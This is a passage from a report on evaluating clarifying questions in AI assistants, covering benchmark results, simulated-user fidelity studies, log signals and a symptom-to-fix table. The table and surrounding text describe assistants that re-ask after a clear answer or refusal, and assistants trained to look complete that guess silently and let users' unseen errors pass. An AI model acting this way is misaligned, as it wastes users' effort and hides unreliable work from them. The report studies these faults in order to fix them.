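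Scores have changed less on other tests. In *KlinikeBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 asked 85.5% of the required questions, Opus 5 asked 89.9% and Opus 5.5 asked 84.4%. The share of tasks they passed rose from 16.8% to 29.4%, then fell slightly to 28.8%, so the later models improved mainly at other parts of the work. Gemini Flash 3.5 and 3.8 asked 76.6% and 76.5% of the required questions.

In the paired test of agents, OpenAI's and DeepSeek's newer models got better at acting and worse at stopping. Claude and Gemini models improved at stopping by 13 and 22 points. However, the oldest Claude tested was the small Haiku and the newest was the large Opus, and the Gemini comparison was between a Flash and a Pro model, so size may explain as much of the gain as age does. Overall, the results show progress in health but no steady trend elsewhere. A developer who switches to a newer model should run the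 paired test again, since the new model may ask less.

### What simulated users get wrong

Most of these tests, like most of the training methods, depend on simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. Both groups played airline and shop customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent.

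The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. These simulators tended to give details in complete, polite sentences. GPT-4o wrote short messages in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people. A person might open with only a first name and a vague mention of a return, while a simulator gives the full name, email address, order number and date. An agent tested on the simulator has less to ask about, so the test will underestimate how much its questions matter.

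As in training, a simulator that always has the answer can also make questions look more useful than they are. The two errors don't predictably cancel out.

Using a stronger model doesn't reliably help, and neither does describing the problem to it. In a small trial of 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini how real customers behave. Some of its behaviors moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

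Simulated users also react to mistakes differently from real users. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined 1,777 real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's. It compared the user's next message with one written by GPT-6 Luna. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Luna's messages contained pushback 27.1% of the time in both cases.

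Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When another model judged the assistant's position incorrect, Luna disputed it 49% of the time after a challenge and 58% after an endorsement, compared with 24% and 12% for real users. Luna sometimes even corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. A test with such a user would overstate how many errors people catch, making an assistant that guesses and waits for corrections look better than it is. The size of the effect may not carry over to clarifying questions, because users know their own wishes better than they know the facts about black holes. The effect also varies by simulator. Claude Opus 5.5 responded to challenges and endorsements more like people did, though it pushed back about twice as often.

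Simulated users match some demographic groups and dialects less well than others, according to work cited in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated users and environments. An assistant tuned on simulated users could therefore ask the right amount for one group and too much for another. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing and found a large gap in behavior. As a first step, it suggests combining simulators that miss different behaviors.

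*Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) lists several ways to check a simulator: compare overall patterns such as message length and success rate, grade single messages for naturalness, or compare whole conversations with human ones side by side. To check how a simulator handles clarifying questions, a tester could cut off 200 real conversations right after the assistant's question, have the simulator write the next message, and compare how often the simulator and the real users answer, say "not sure", give a wrong answer or ignore the question.

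Even a realistic simulator can't establish how well an assistant works for people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field to see whether the agents rank the same way. People's judgments need checking too. In their study, people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that had failed the automatic check, and rated a third of those that had passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements come from faults in the automatic check, which accepts only one final state of the database. Others may come from errors that the customer couldn't see.

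### What live use can show

Once an assistant is in use, its logs contain several signs of over-asking and under-asking, all of them ambiguous.

| Sign | What it suggests | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The user corrects a guess | The assistant should have asked or looked it up | Users who didn't notice, or who fixed it themselves |
| The user ignores a question | The answer wasn't worth the trouble | Users who were away or didn't know the answer |
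| The user abandons the conversation | The user lost patience | Users who already had what they needed |
| The user edits the output | The assistant guessed a preference wrongly | Edits made in another program, and changes of mind |

Corrections are the most direct sign, but programs that count them miss many. The model Huang used to detect pushback found only about 45% of the disagreements that people had labelled in a public collection. Of the cases it reported as pushback, people had labelled 88% as negative feedback. If both rates held for corrections in a product, there would be about 196 real corrections for every 100 reported. A developer can find the rates for their own product by reading a few hundred conversations.

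Users don't correct every wrong guess, so a developer also needs to ask a random sample of the users who made no correction whether their results were right. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 guesses and users correct 50, which suggests an error rate of 5%. If 10% of the sampled results were wrong, the other 950 guesses include about 95 more errors, and the true rate is about 14.5%.

Corrections per guess is a better measure than corrections per conversation, which can fall just because the assistant guesses less. Even corrections per guess can fall without the guesses getting better. If answering questions makes users check less carefully, as in the smart-lock experiment, they will correct fewer wrong guesses.

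Automatic monitors can track trends across more conversations than anyone could read. OpenAI reports that the share of ChatGPT's health replies with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. A similar monitor could flag replies that depend on a detail the user never gave. It would count how often the assistant guesses, but someone would still have to check how often the guesses were wrong.

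A developer can test whether asking helps by picking a harmless detail for which asking and guessing have similar estimated drawbacks, then randomly assigning the assistant to ask or guess about it in each request. Without random assignment, the comparison would be misleading, because the assistant asks more on hard requests. The developer can then compare the final results, the time users spent and how many came back. Detecting a fall in wrong results from 15% to 10% takes about 700 requests in each group. The trial should exclude allergies, payments and anything else irreversible.

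### From symptom to fix

When the tests and the logs point to a problem, the table gives the likeliest cause to check first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| It asks as often on complete requests as on incomplete ones | An instruction to ask, with no check on whether the answer matters | Have it compare the results under two plausible answers before asking |
| It seldom asks, and users often correct it | Training that rewards replies for looking complete | List the details it must never guess, and score whole conversations in training |
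| Users rarely correct it, but samples contain many errors | Users can't see the guesses | State assumptions in the first line |
| Users ignore its questions | They don't know the answer or have left | Ask about things they can observe, and continue on a stated assumption where that is safe |
| It asks good questions but the work is poor | The answers get lost in the conversation | Have it write out the full request before starting |
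| It asks again after a clear answer or a refusal | It doesn't keep track of what is settled | Keep a list of open points, and treat "just pick one" as an answer |
| It does well in tests and badly in use | The simulated users are too helpful, or too many test requests are incomplete | Add vague and mistaken replies, and match the share of incomplete requests to real use |
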